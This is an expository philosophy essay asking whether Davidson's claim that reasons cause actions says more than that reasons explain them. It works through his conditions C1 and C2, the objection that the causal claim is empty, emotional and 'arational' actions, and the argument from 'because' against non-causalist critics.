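# Does Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions say more than that reasons explain them?

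## What Davidson claimed and why it can look empty

People can usually give a reason for what they do on purpose. If a woman crosses the road and a friend asks why, she might say that she wanted to catch the bus on the other side. Philosophers of action disagree about what kind of explanation she has given. Causalists hold that it is a causal explanation. On their view, her desire to catch the bus and her belief that it stopped there together caused her to cross. Non-causalists agree that her reason explains what she did, but deny that it does so by giving a cause. Much of the modern debate goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a short paper that the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) published in 1963 in defence of causalism.

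Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, trace the paper partly to a dissertation on action that Davidson's student Dan Bennett wrote after a year in England with the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire. Thinking about Bennett's work, Davidson decided that nothing about reason explanations prevented them from being causal, though most of his colleagues believed the opposite.

In his paper, Davidson asked how a reason is related to an action when citing the agent's own reason explains what the agent did. He called such an explanation a rationalization, but he did not mean an excuse made up afterwards, as the word suggests in everyday English. "Reason explanation" is a plainer name. He answered that reason explanations are a kind of causal explanation, and he presented this as the ancient and commonsense view, which recent writers had needlessly abandoned.

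### The switch, the light and the prowler

In Davidson's main example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. He treats actions as events, which are dated occurrences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, events are essentially open to redescription. "Flipping the switch" and "alerting the prowler" refer to the same occurrence, much as two names can refer to the same person.

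The man's reason, that he wanted to turn on the light, explains his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler. Davidson adds that it does not explain his illuminating the room either, since that would require mentioning a want to have the room lit. But the flipping and the alerting are one event. If a reason explanation simply linked a reason to an event, whatever explained the flipping would also explain the alerting, and we would have to say that the man alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light. So a reason explains an action under some descriptions and not under others. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, draws the natural conclusion that the man's wants and beliefs make the difference between the intentional and the unintentional here. He wanted the light on and knew the switch would do it, but he had no such want or knowledge about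 a prowler.

Davidson builds this into his account of what a reason is. A primary reason, in his terminology, consists of a pro attitude, meaning any attitude in favour of actions of some kind, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. His first condition, C1, requires a primary reason for an action A under a description d to consist of the agent's favouring actions that have some property F and believing that A, described as d, has F. In the example, A is the event at the switch, d is "flipping the switch" and F is the property of turning on the light. If d is instead "alerting the prowler", the condition fails, because the man has no belief that alerting a prowler would turn on a light.

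The pro attitude is general rather than directed at one particular action. Many other actions would have satisfied the man as well as that flick of his finger at 9.42 in the evening. People seldom state both the pro attitude and the belief. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing need not add that she wants to stop it.

C1 specifies what a primary reason consists of, but not how the reason bears on the action. Davidson therefore adds a second condition, C2, that the primary reason for an action is its cause. His example is a man who exercised, wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it. All of that could be true even if the man exercised for some quite different reason. Davidson thought we could say that he exercised because of this desire and belief only if they caused him to exercise. Both conditions are necessary but, as Speaks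 points out, Davidson did not claim in 1963 that a fitting belief and desire which cause behaviour are always enough to make it an action done for that reason.

### The philosophers on the other side

Davidson's opponents agreed that reasons explain actions but doubted that causes had anything to do with it. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, treated motives as dispositions. On his view, to say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that his boasting fits a law-like pattern, in which he does what he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he sees a chance of winning them. No feeling of vanity has to come first and trigger the boasting. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), accepted that there are mental causes but distinguished them from motives and intentions. Alvarez gives an example of each in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*. Someone who sees a face at the window and jumps in fright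 has jumped from a mental cause, whereas someone who jumps to reach a book on a shelf has a reason, and Anscombe thought it a mistake to call that reason the cause. A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We learn from the driver's intention that raising his arm was signalling, and Melden held that causal explanation is irrelevant to this kind of understanding. He also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a motive is not logically distinct from the action it explains. Hampshire wrote that philosophers ought to find the connection between reasons and actions "altogether mysterious", and rejected Aristotle's attempt to explain it by treating wanting as a causal factor.

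Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, complains that Davidson grouped together opponents who disagreed sharply with one another. R. S. Peters, for instance, denied that an agent's reasons are causes but accepted causal explanations of behaviour by motives and other factors. According to Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, the opponents shared the conviction that explaining an action by its reason is wholly different from explaining an event by its cause.

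Davidson's opponents lost quickly. Buckareff (2014), in *Reasons and Causes*, recalls that when Davidson's paper came out, many philosophers thought the view he defended was obviously mistaken. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, describes it as the dominant view in action theory. According to the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, philosophers now often take it to be obviously true. This reversal should arouse some suspicion. Davidson may have had the better arguments, or philosophers may have come to use the word "cause" so loosely that the thesis no longer contained anything to object to.

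### The emptiness charge

That suspicion is the emptiness charge, the objection that C2 adds nothing to the claim that reasons explain actions. Critics can argue for it in at least four ways. These arguments start from different words in Davidson's account, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

Davidson uses the term "pro attitude" so broadly that it is hard to see what an intentional action without one would look like. His list includes desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions, and it covers traits that last a lifetime as well as momentary whims. A pro attitude does not even require approval, since Davidson allows for a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally gives in to it without ever believing it worth doing. A clerk who loathes her job but stamps a form because the rules require it has a pro attitude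 towards following the rules. If a man hums and insists that he does so for no reason, Davidson's reply is that he has no *further* reason besides wanting to hum.

A participant in *Reading Group*, an online discussion of the paper, calls the pro attitude "an almost empty notion" in this sense, even while expounding Davidson sympathetically. Davidson partly grants the point. He says that if we use "wanting" for every pro attitude, then when an agent acts for no further reason, we can infer the want merely from the fact that the agent acted intentionally. A critic will then object that hearing that the agent had a pro attitude apparently tells us only that the action was intentional, which we already knew. C2 would therefore name as the action's cause something that seems merely implied by calling the action "intentional".

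A critic might instead accept all the attitudes and object to the word "cause". Suppose a speaker decides to say "X caused Y" of a reason and an action whenever it is correct to say "she did Y because of X". C2 then follows at once from the claim that reasons explain actions, and Anscombe could have accepted it by changing only her use of a word. This usage is not far-fetched. The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood, in a passage that Sandis quotes, allowed historians to speak of causes provided they used the word "in a special sense". A historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what thought made Brutus decide to do it. Collingwood was willing to call that thought the cause of the stabbing, but he insisted that it is the inside of the event and not something separate from it. No causalist of Davidson's kind would count him as an ally, even though he spoke of causes.

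Summaries of Davidson's view do not always block the thin reading, on which calling reasons causes only means that they explain actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he holds that a reason explains an action "just inasmuch as" it is that action's cause. This can mean that the reason explains the action because it causes it, but a critic will take it to mean that reasons count as causes just inasmuch as they explain. A participant in the *Reading Group* thread raises the same worry about the word "because", objecting that Davidson may not start from the remark that people act *because* they have pro attitudes if the remark already treats the pro attitude as a cause, since that is what he had to show. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, makes the narrower complaint that classing reason explanations as causal "does no explanatory work" when the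 question is how we establish which of our reasons we acted on. That complaint could be right even if "cause" means more than "explain".

Causalists can reply that they mean "cause" in its full sense. On the orthodox view, as McGinn describes it in *Are Reasons Causes?*, "cause" has the same meaning when we say that a desire caused an action as when we say that smoking causes cancer or that a collision made something move. Davidson's 1963 wording also suggests this reading, since he called rationalization a species of *ordinary* causal explanation, though the version in his collected essays omits the adjective. But a contributor to the same *Reading Group* thread argues that causalists face a dilemma. If "cause" is left "general and open-ended", Davidson's conclusion doesn't follow, and if it is tied to mechanistic philosophy and efficient causality, the conclusion follows but becomes implausible.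 Efficient causality is the kind of causation in which one thing brings about a change in another, as opposed to being its purpose.

An anonymous forum post carries no authority, but the dilemma is a natural one, and its second half has a respectable precedent in Melden. He thought that an agent whose desires worked on him as causes would be "a helpless victim" of whatever went on in him, and so would not be doing anything at all. The dilemma also differs from the complaint that "cause" merely relabels "because". On the dilemma, C2 can be a definite claim, but then nobody should believe it. The post gives no argument that these two readings are the only ones. There may be a third, stronger than a bare "because" but weaker than billiard-ball causation, and if there is, the dilemma fails.

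The last argument for the charge starts from the definition of action. Rust (2007), in *Difficulties with Davidson's account of action (I)*, begins with Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. On a plausible reading, Rust says, Davidson's answer is a certain sort of cause. An arm's going up is an action if the person's beliefs and desires caused it, and otherwise it is a twitch or a reflex. Rust compares this to motion sickness, which is roughly a queasy feeling caused by motion. Someone who has the same feeling on stable ground does not have motion sickness. So "because of the motion" is a useless answer to a passenger who wants to know why she has motion sickness. Rust takes from the philosopher James Woodward the requirement that an explanation must cite something whose relevance was not already plain from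 the description of what we wanted to explain. If "action" already means a movement caused by beliefs and desires, then citing beliefs and desires as the cause of an action fails this requirement.

Rust allows that beliefs and desires may causally explain the bodily *movement*, but he claims that they cannot causally explain the action, which is what Davidson set out to explain. This conclusion is milder than Melden's, since it allows reasons to be causes and objects only to offering them as causal explanations of actions. Rust also admits that he may have misread Davidson, who nowhere in the 1963 paper fully defines action by its causes. Even if he did misread him, the objection needs only the necessary condition that nothing counts as an action unless some belief and pro attitude caused it. Anyone who knows this condition and knows that something was an action can already work out that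 it had a cause of that kind.

### How to tell whether a claim adds anything

It is easier to call a philosophical thesis empty than to show that it is, so we need a test. A commitment of Davidson's is substantive if "reasons explain actions" could be true while the commitment is false, and if something could count against the commitment. The first condition rules out restatements, and the second rules out new claims that nothing could ever count for or against.

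An experiment can count against a thesis, but so can a convincing counterexample or a conflict with something we have better grounds to believe. Some philosophers accept that reasons explain actions and deny that they cause them. This is a good sign that the causal claim says more, but it isn't proof, because philosophers sometimes contradict themselves without noticing, and a causalist may say that these philosophers did. Davidson's causal claim combines several commitments, about attitudes, events and laws among other things. To test each one, one has to describe a case in which the explanation holds and the commitment fails, and see whether the description makes sense. There is no reason to expect the same verdict on all of them.

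Motion sickness can illustrate the test. Suppose we start from the statement that a ferry passenger has motion sickness, and three people each add a claim. The first says that motion brought on her queasiness. This fails the first part of the test because, given what "motion sickness" means, the starting statement could not be true if the added claim were false. The second says that her queasiness comes from a conflict between signals from her eyes and her inner ear. This passes both parts, because she could have motion sickness even if that theory were wrong, and a researcher could look for evidence against it, for example by checking whether people whose inner ears do not work still get sick at sea. The third says that a sea spirit, which leaves no trace of any kind, chose her to be ill. This passes the first part, because she could have motion sickness without the spirit's help, but it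 fails the second, because nothing could count against it.

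## Whether every action has a belief and a desire behind it

C1 pairs a pro attitude with a belief. We can test whether it adds anything to the statement that reasons explain actions by looking for someone who acted for a reason but lacked one of the two. Davidson's list of pro attitudes is so long that it is hard to find anyone who lacked the attitude, but it is easier to find someone who lacked the belief. Some philosophers also object that neither the attitude nor the belief is the agent's reason.

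### How little it takes to want something

In everyday speech, "I wanted to" often contrasts with "I had to". A nurse who stays past the end of her shift because a patient needs her may say truthfully that she didn't want to stay. Like the clerk who stamps forms because the rules require it, she still has a pro attitude in Davidson's sense. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints the 1963 paper, Davidson (2001) acknowledges the everyday contrast but thinks it natural enough to treat every pro attitude as a kind of wanting. He says that wanting seems pallid beside lusting, but that it would be odd to deny that someone who lusts after a cup of coffee wants it.

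Either approval or inclination is enough for a pro attitude, so the nurse who approves of staying without feeling inclined to has one, and so does the man who has a yen to drink paint but doesn't approve of drinking it. To act without any pro attitude, an agent would have to do something on purpose while neither feeling drawn to it nor seeing anything to be said for it. The man who hums for no reason is the obvious candidate, but Davidson replies that he has no *further* reason, which already assumes that he wants to hum.

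If we accept Davidson's reading of "for no reason", nothing an agent could say about herself would establish that she acted intentionally without a pro attitude. Davidson admits that a want of this kind gives us only "minimal information" about why she acted. He also says that the reading is not essential to his argument, but he includes it because it leaves room to define an intentional action as one that the agent does for a reason.

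Attributing a particular primary reason to someone carries information, even if the general claim that there is always one to attribute does not, so it would be too quick to conclude that C1 is empty. If we already know that a woman acted on purpose, we learn next to nothing from "She had some pro attitude or other", but nobody explains an action that way. Davidson insists that we have to say what it was about the action that appealed to the agent, not just that it appealed. If we know that James goes to church to please his mother, we know his intention, but not whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty. These would be different primary reasons, and we could be wrong about which one he had. Humming for its own sake is an exception, because the only thing that appeals about it is that it is humming.

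### Nagel on desires that follow from the action

The philosopher Thomas Nagel turned the suspicion about ascribed desires into an argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He opposed the view, associated with Hume, that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. He wanted to show that the thought of other people's interests, or of one's own future, could be enough to move someone to act. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, quotes the key passage in full, traces its influence and then tries to refute the argument.

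Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which a person arrives at for some reason. Philippa Foot, who took up his argument, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He certainly wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but this follows merely from his acting on the thought that shopping will keep him fed. Nagel concludes that the desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of the thought's moving him, and that it need not be a cause of his action. Whatever explains his shopping also explains his having the desire, and that explanation might not involve any earlier desire.

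John McDowell endorsed the argument and called such a desire "simply consequential" on our taking the man to act for the reason we cite. According to Pigden, Jonathan Dancy went further in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and treated every desire this way, including those that Nagel had allowed some causal role.

If Nagel is right, C1 is only trivially true, because we can always ascribe a pro attitude once we have accepted that the agent acted for a reason. C2 may be false, because according to C2 the pro attitude and the belief together cause the action, and the pro attitude may cause nothing. Nagel's view does not support Anscombe or Melden, however, because the belief could still be a cause.

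Pigden thinks the argument is a fallacy, and he is right about the step he attacks. If John is a son, he has or had parents, but it doesn't follow that they played no causal part in producing him. The inference from son to parents holds because being a son involves having parents who produced you. Similarly, if nobody can act on the thought that shopping will prevent hunger without wanting to avoid hunger, this may be because acting on such a thought requires a desire that plays a causal part.

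This answers Nagel but does not prove that desires cause anything. To prove that, Pigden needs "desire" to be a causal concept, as "parent" is. He tested this with a questionnaire completed by 65 students at Oxford Brookes University and 74 at the University of Otago. In one question, Alice flips a switch, believing that this will turn on the light, and the students had to say whether a desire for the light caused her to flip it. About 72% at Oxford Brookes and 89% at Otago said yes. These answers are some evidence of how people talk, but they do not settle the dispute. The emptiness charge depends on using "cause" to mean only "explain", and a student who uses the word that way would also say yes.

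Pigden's account of desire helps more. Roughly, someone who wants Y is in a state that disposes her to do whatever she comes to believe will lead to Y, and to remove whatever stands in the way. A person who really wants to whistle, for example, will take out her chewing gum. So if the shopper wants to avoid hunger and finds the shop closed, he should have some inclination to try another one or to ask a neighbour for food. Suppose instead that he goes home without having changed his mind about anything, and feels no inclination to do anything else about tomorrow's meals. We would then have grounds to doubt that he ever wanted to avoid hunger, even though he set out because he thought the trip would prevent it. Pigden would find such a man psychologically weird but conceivable, so he denies that acting on such a thought guarantees the corresponding desire.

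This is awkward for Nagel, who started from that guarantee, but it also helps the case that C1 is substantive. If wanting is a disposition that reaches past the present action, someone could act on a consideration without the matching want, and his behavior in other circumstances could count against ascribing it to him. C1 then passes both parts of the test for a substantive claim. If a want is only what we ascribe to anybody who acts on purpose, C1 fails the first part. Davidson did not choose between these readings in 1963. His list includes lifelong traits such as a love of children, which look like dispositions. It also includes the passing fancy that prompts a single action, where the action may be our only evidence of the want.

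### Actions done out of emotion

The belief in C1 is easier to challenge than the pro attitude. Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) collects things people do intentionally in the grip of an emotion, such as jumping for joy or kicking a door in anger. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen 2015) discusses her case of Jane, who hates Joan and knowingly gouges holes in a picture of her. Hursthouse grants that Jane wants to gouge the picture, but finds no belief that connects the gouging with anything else Jane wants. Jane need not believe that it will hurt Joan, give her pleasure or express her hatred. She hates Joan, feels she has to do it, and does it. Hursthouse calls such actions arational. The agent does them intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have done them without the emotion.

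Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked the simplest belief. Another of her cases is a man who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. Smith says this man desires to roll around in the clothes and believes he can do so just by doing what he is doing. He concedes that this is "distinctly unsatisfying", because we still want to know why anyone would desire that. He uses the grief to explain the desire. But he thinks the belief and desire are what make the rolling an action rather than something that merely happens to the man.

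Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, finds two faults in a similar reply. The reply is that an angry man who kicks the refrigerator wants to kick it and believes that moving his leg in a certain way will result in his kicking it. On Davidson's account, this desire and belief would show that he moved his leg intentionally, but the question was about the kick. Speaks also finds it far from obvious that people always have such beliefs about their limbs.

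A defender of C1 can avoid both faults with an even simpler reply. C1 requires only that the agent believe that his action, under some description, has the property he favours. In the case of the refrigerator, the description can be "kicking the refrigerator" and the property can be being a kick at the refrigerator. Anyone who knows what he is doing believes that his kicking the refrigerator is a kick at the refrigerator.

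This defence works for every action, because if the property may repeat the action's description, no intentional action could lack the fitting belief. The belief then adds as little to the description of the action as the want to hum does. If the property must instead be a further feature that the agent sees in the action, then Jane and the widower acted intentionally without a primary reason.

Even then, Hursthouse's cases are not strictly counterexamples to C1. Davidson used C1 to say what a primary reason consists of when there is one, and Hursthouse holds that in her cases there is none. He could accept the cases and give up only the definition of intentional action as action done for a reason, which he had said his argument did not need. Pacherie, in *The Role of Emotions in the Explanation of Action*, describes a similar attitude among those who explain actions by beliefs and desires.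 They see their task as explaining what makes actions rational, so they regard emotional actions as outside their models' scope.

The broader claim, that every intentional action has a belief and a desire behind it, is in serious doubt. Peter Goldie tried to defend it by attributing a wish to Jane. She desires to scratch out Joan's eyes and imagines doing so, but civilised restraint keeps her from trying, and she attacks the picture instead. Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine all this and do nothing, so the wish does not explain why she picks up something sharp. A wish of this kind also would not explain why someone kicks a table that doesn't represent anyone.

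Scarantino and Nielsen hold that emotions cause such actions directly, without a belief and a desire. On their view, an emotion is a tendency to act that takes priority over a person's other aims. Some arational actions still serve the emotion's original goal, while others resemble what animals do when their motivations conflict or are thwarted. If this is correct, Jane's gouging has a cause, but not the kind that Davidson named. One can therefore deny that every action has a belief and a desire behind it without rejecting causal explanation. The broad claim is not a truism either, because it competes with another account of what causes the same behaviour.

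### Whether a reason is a state of mind

Hursthouse and her critics assume that any reason for an action consists of attitudes. Alvarez denies this in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013). Suppose a gardener waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. If you ask for her reason, she will talk about water and sunshine, not herself. She must be aware that water evaporates in the sun for this to be her reason. But Alvarez thinks it a mistake to infer that her *knowing* it is her reason, because the fact about water is what counts in favour of waiting until dusk.

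Glock agrees that the reason is what the agent believes, not her believing it. He takes an example from Friedrich Waismann, who tried in the 1930s to summarise Wittgenstein's position. If someone challenges a sum I have done, I can defend it by citing the laws of arithmetic, but not by saying that I was paying attention to those laws. My attention may have caused me to get the sum right, but it isn't part of what makes the answer correct.

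If Alvarez and Glock are right, C1 misidentifies the gardener's reason without misdescribing her psychology, since she believes that water evaporates in the sun and has the goal of saving water. Davidson knew that people often give reasons without mentioning their attitudes. For example, "You stepped on my toes" can explain and justify my stepping on yours. But he pointed out that your stepping on my toes explains nothing unless I believe that you did it, whereas my belief explains my action even if the belief is false.

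False beliefs are the hard case for anyone who thinks that reasons are facts. Suppose the gardener waits until dusk because she thinks the council has banned daytime watering, but it hasn't. Her reason can't be the fact that there is a ban, since there isn't one. "She waited because there was a ban" is false, but "she waited because she believed there was a ban" is true, so her state of mind seems to explain what she did. She would have thought and done the same if there had been a ban, so her state of mind seems to explain her waiting in that case too. Her goal also seems to be part of the explanation, since someone who knew all about evaporation but wanted to waste as much water as possible would not wait until dusk.

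Alvarez replies that "her believing that there was a ban" is ambiguous, since it can refer to a mental state or to the fact that she believed there was a ban. When we use the phrase in an explanation, we can always replace it with "the fact that she believed it". Saying what the gardener believed explains her action by citing a psychological fact, just as saying that a man is diabetic explains his by citing a medical fact. Neither fact is a state inside anyone. The supposed ban was only an apparent reason for waiting, while the fact that she believed in it is the reason that explains why she waited. Dancy, as Alvarez reports him, holds that the agent's having the belief is only an "enabling condition", which has to hold for the explanation to work but is not part of what explains the action.

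A causalist can accept Alvarez's point about the phrase and still hold that mental states cause actions. If it is a fact that the gardener believed in a ban, then presumably she was in a state of believing in it, and this state could have caused her to wait. Alvarez says on the causalist's behalf that when an agent acts for a reason, mental states and events appropriately related to that reason cause the action. In the original example, these states would be the gardener's knowing that water evaporates in the sun and her having the goal of saving water. Glock discusses a similar interpretation of Davidson, on which the onset of an attitude causes the action and the content of the attitude rationalizes the action.

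Alvarez and Glock both say that this retreat gives up the claim that reasons are causes, though Alvarez leaves open whether reason explanations might be causal in some weaker way. "Primary reason" was always Davidson's technical term for the pair of attitudes, so the causalist may reply that C2 still applies to the pair. But Davidson set out to explain how the agent's own reason relates to what she does. If the gardener's own reason is a fact about water, C2 is not about her reason, and we still need to know how that fact explains her waiting.

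Davidson's original account was attractive partly because the same pair of attitudes both showed what the agent saw in the action and caused it. After the retreat, the fact about water counts in favour of waiting, the gardener's states of mind cause the waiting, and the causalist has to say what the "appropriate relation" between the fact and those states is. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, notes that philosophers often conclude from such considerations that justifying reasons and causally motivating reasons are different sorts of thing.

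Alvarez also doubts that the retreat lets causalists fit reason explanations into a purely physical world, as they had hoped. They want to say that the relevant mental states are brain states, and that these cause the bodily movements in which actions consist. She objects that "bodily movement" can mean either my raising my arm or my arm's rising. States of my brain cause my arm to rise. But my raising it, she argues, is my *causing* it to rise, and causing an event cannot be the same as the event caused. Davidson claimed in 1987 that my raising my arm and my arm's rising are a single event. He could answer Alvarez by denying that raising an arm is a separate event of causing. "Raising" would then describe the arm's rising by its cause, much as "motion sickness" describes a queasy feeling by its cause. Whatever caused the rising would therefore have caused the raising.

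The retreat does help the causalist against the emptiness charge. "She waited until dusk because water evaporates in sunshine" does not mention any state of mind. Someone who adds that her knowledge and her goal caused her to wait makes a further claim, which Dancy could reject while accepting the explanation. But the causalist's claim is more substantive because it is no longer about the gardener's reason.

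## From having a reason to acting for it

The gardener might wait until dusk only because the afternoon sun gives her headaches, even though she knows about evaporation and wants to save water. Her wish to save water would then give her a reason to wait, but she wouldn't be waiting for that reason. Davidson's main argument for C2, the condition that the primary reason for an action is its cause, starts from cases like this.

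### The argument from "because"

Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by justifying it. Davidson agrees that every reason justifies in a thin sense, since it shows that the agent saw something to be said for the action. But if justifying an action means only that the agent had attitudes that made it reasonable, then justifying it does not fully explain it. A person can have those attitudes and do the action, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". We could stretch "justifying" to include the idea that he acted because he had the reason, but we would still have to explain that "because".

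Suppose that the man in Davidson's exercise example runs every morning with a friend, and that he does it for the company. He sincerely wants to lose weight, and he knows that running helps. If we join these facts with "and", we get a true sentence. But it is false that he runs *because* he wants to lose weight and thinks running will do it. Davidson asks what we would have to add to make this true. We can set out his argument in six steps:

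1. A person can have a reason for an action, and do the action, without doing it for that reason.
2. The person has the fitting pro attitude and belief in such a case, just as when she does act for the reason.
3. So acting for a reason takes more than fitting attitudes and a matching action. Something has to turn "and" into "because".
4. Causation can supply what is missing, since the attitudes may cause the action in one case and not in the other.
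5. No other account supplies it.
6. So the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Non-causalists can accept step 1. D'Oro, who defends non-causalism in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, illustrates the step with her own example. She went to a philosophy conference in Dublin. Its theme was close to her heart, and she had also always wanted to see the city. Her partner asked whether she had had a nice holiday, implying that the theme only justified the trip and that the city was her real reason for going. D'Oro agrees that a reason that only justifies an action differs from the reason for which someone acts, but denies that we need causes to explain the difference.

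### Why a pattern is not enough

Many of Davidson's opponents took from Wittgenstein's later work the idea that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern. Someone who doesn't know chess may find it pointless when a player gives up a pawn, until she learns that the move is a gambit. Davidson accepts that we often explain actions by redescribing them in this way. But he denies that this rules out causes, because we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. For example, if we say that an injured man was burned, we redescribe his injury by saying what caused it.

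Davidson also denies that talk of patterns tells us how reasons explain actions, since the pattern contains both the reason and the action. A cause and its effect form a pattern too, and that pattern explains the effect. If a reason and an action form a different kind of pattern, he says, his opponents must identify it.

Davidson presses this point against Melden's explanation of why the signalling driver raises his arm, and asks what pattern the explanation relies on. If it is the familiar pattern of someone doing something for a reason, it would explain why the driver raised his arm, but it would take for granted the relation we wanted to understand.

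The pattern might instead consist of the driver's circumstances. He is approaching a turn, and he knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. Even if anyone who raises his arm in these circumstances counts as signalling, the driver may have raised his to wave to a friend on the pavement. The motorist behind him may still have rightly taken him to be turning. The driver had a reason to raise his arm, but it wasn't the reason why he raised it, and adding more traffic rules to the pattern will not change this.

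This is a good objection to patterns made up of rules and circumstances, but it is less clear that the objection works against a pattern that includes the rest of the driver's life. If we learn that he never signals and always waves to that friend, we have grounds for thinking that he was waving. Davidson would reply that we have only learned which explanation is more likely, and that we still don't know what would make that explanation true.

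### An argument that depends on its rivals

Kietzmann classifies Davidson's argument as an inference to the best explanation and concludes that it is "no more than a challenge". What philosophers now call Davidson's challenge is the demand that non-causalists explain how acting for a reason differs from merely having that reason while acting. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, describes it as the demand to connect an agent's reasons with what she actually does, not only with what she ought to do.

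Davidson was open about arguing by elimination. He wrote that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for treating wants as causal factors, as Aristotle did, was that only this promised to explain the connection that Hampshire had found mysterious. This is a reasonable way to argue, but the conclusion is only as good as the list of alternatives considered, and Davidson's list in 1963 was short.

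Steps 1 to 3 are well supported, and they show that fit is not enough. To reach causation, Davidson also needs step 5, but the examples of the runner and the driver give it little support. They show that a person can have a particular desire and belief whether or not he acts for their sake, but not that everything else in his mind could also be the same. Perhaps the man who runs for company does not intend to lose weight by this very run, as he would if he were running to lose weight. The philosopher Carl Ginet answers the challenge along these lines, with an intention that accompanies the action and need not cause it.

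To rule out an answer of this kind by example, Davidson would need two runners who share all their desires, beliefs and intentions but run for different reasons. It is doubtful that such a pair is possible. A causalist may find them easy to imagine, but someone who agrees with Ginet will say that the description contradicts itself. The example would therefore probably not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept causalism.

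A non-causalist could also refuse to look for a missing element. Davidson complains that if causes are irrelevant, we have no analysis of the "because" in "He did it because ...". But some notions may have no analysis, and some philosophers believe causation is one of them. This refusal is not very satisfying, because it leaves us unable to say how the two runners' cases differ. Still, it is a possible position, and Davidson gives no argument that every "because" must have an analysis.

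Step 4 needs a qualification, since Davidson calls adding C2 only "the basic move". Attitudes can cause behaviour in strange ways that do not amount to acting for a reason, so causation could be at most part of the difference between having a reason and acting for it.

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, defends causalism but thinks that this argument for it fails, because Ginet and others have met the challenge. He also points out that several different claims are called causalism. Suppose that Amelie has two reasons to go to Chicago, to see Carol and to see Steve, and that she goes only to see Carol. One claim is that her reason for going caused her to go. A stronger claim is that it was her reason for going *in virtue of* causing her to go. The weaker claim could be true without the stronger one if reasons always caused actions but something else made them the reasons for which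 people acted. Davidson's wording of C2 states only the weaker claim, but his argument needs the stronger one, because causation is supposed to distinguish the reason Amelie acted for from the reason she merely had.

Capraru's own argument starts from the fact that people very often do what they have reason to do. This would be unsurprising if reasons tended to cause the actions they favour, but he thinks it would be a staggering coincidence if they did not. The argument has the advantage of not depending on the failure of Ginet's answer. Even if an accompanying intention determines which reason Amelie acted for, we still have to explain why her desires and her travels so regularly agree. But this agreement alone does not establish what determines her reason, since her trip to Chicago fits her wish to see Steve and her wish to see Carol equally well. Capraru therefore offers the argument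 first of all in support of the weaker claim.

### How we tell which reason it was

Hutto complained in 1999 that the causal claim does not help us establish which reason someone acted on. Suppose D'Oro's partner wants to know whether she went to Dublin for the conference or for the city. A causalist tells him that her reason was whichever one caused her to go. He still has to find out which one that was, and he will do this by thinking about what she is like and what she usually cares about.

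Kietzmann develops a similar objection from the work of Georg Henrik von Wright. Engineers investigating a bridge collapse try to establish which of several factors caused it, but when we want to know why a friend did something, we look for an explanation that fits the rest of what we know about her and that she could accept herself. Kietzmann argues that causes play no part in this search, or in Davidson's own later theory of interpretation, in which an interpreter tries to interpret a speaker's words, beliefs and desires as largely rational and correct. He quotes Geert Keil's complaint that Davidson picks out the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and then "just calls it the cause, which is not particularly informative".

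Causalists have a good reply. An account of what makes a claim true need not tell us how to find out whether it is true. Telling a detective that the murderer is the person who killed the victim doesn't help her identify the murderer, but killing the victim is still what makes someone the murderer. According to D'Oro, the American philosopher Alfred Mele answered her along these lines in 2013. He conceded that we may never know someone's real reasons, and said that causalists care about what those reasons are.

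The objection also understates how much causal thinking goes into the search. To show how we can identify a reason without appealing to causes, D'Oro describes her daughter coming along to the supermarket. She asks whether the girl would have come if she hadn't known she would get a magazine. The answer is no, so D'Oro concludes that the magazine was the reason. She describes this as staying within "the space of reasons". But an electrician asks the same sort of question about causes when he wonders whether the lights would have gone out if the fuse hadn't blown.

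Asking whether something would have happened anyway can mislead us about reasons in the same way as it does about causes. In *Presumptuous Naturalism*, Hutto imagines that he has promised his wife to wash the dishes before five o'clock. A friend then phones to say that he is coming for tea at four, and Hutto washes up at once because he wants clean cups and a tidy kitchen. He would have washed up before five even without the call, because of his promise, but his reason was the visit. Similarly, if two boys throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it if the first had not. In both cases, the question misleads because a second factor would have done what the first one did. We would expect this parallel if reasons were causes, though it does not prove that they are.

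D'Oro's non-causalist faces a harder case when further questions cannot settle which reason someone acted for. Suppose that Maria cycles to work, belongs to a green party and also wants to lose weight. Each reason fits her character, and each would have been enough to get her on the bicycle. A causalist can say that there is still a fact about which of them moved her, or that both did. D'Oro's non-causalist admits that she may be unable to tell which reason Maria acted for, and accepts that there may be no answer. Bringing in causes at this point, she says, would be like settling a drawn tennis set with a game of football.

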